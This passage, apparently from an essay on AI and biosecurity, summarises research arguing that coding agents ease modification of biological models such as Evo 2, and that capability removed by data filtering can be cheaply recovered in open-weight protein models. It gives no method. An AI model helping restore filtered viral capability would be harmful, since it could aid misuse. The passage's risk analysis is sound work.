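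In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that AI coding agents are making it easier for non-specialists to modify biological models. But they judge the present risk from a modified Evo 2 to be low because other public models already outperform it.

Recovering a score also doesn't necessarily give someone the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links changes in these scores to biological risk, and a person with a restored model would still have to make and test whatever it suggested. Recovery takes so few resources that filtering alone will not keep public viral sequences out of an open-weight protein model, but this doesn't show how dangerous the restored model would be.
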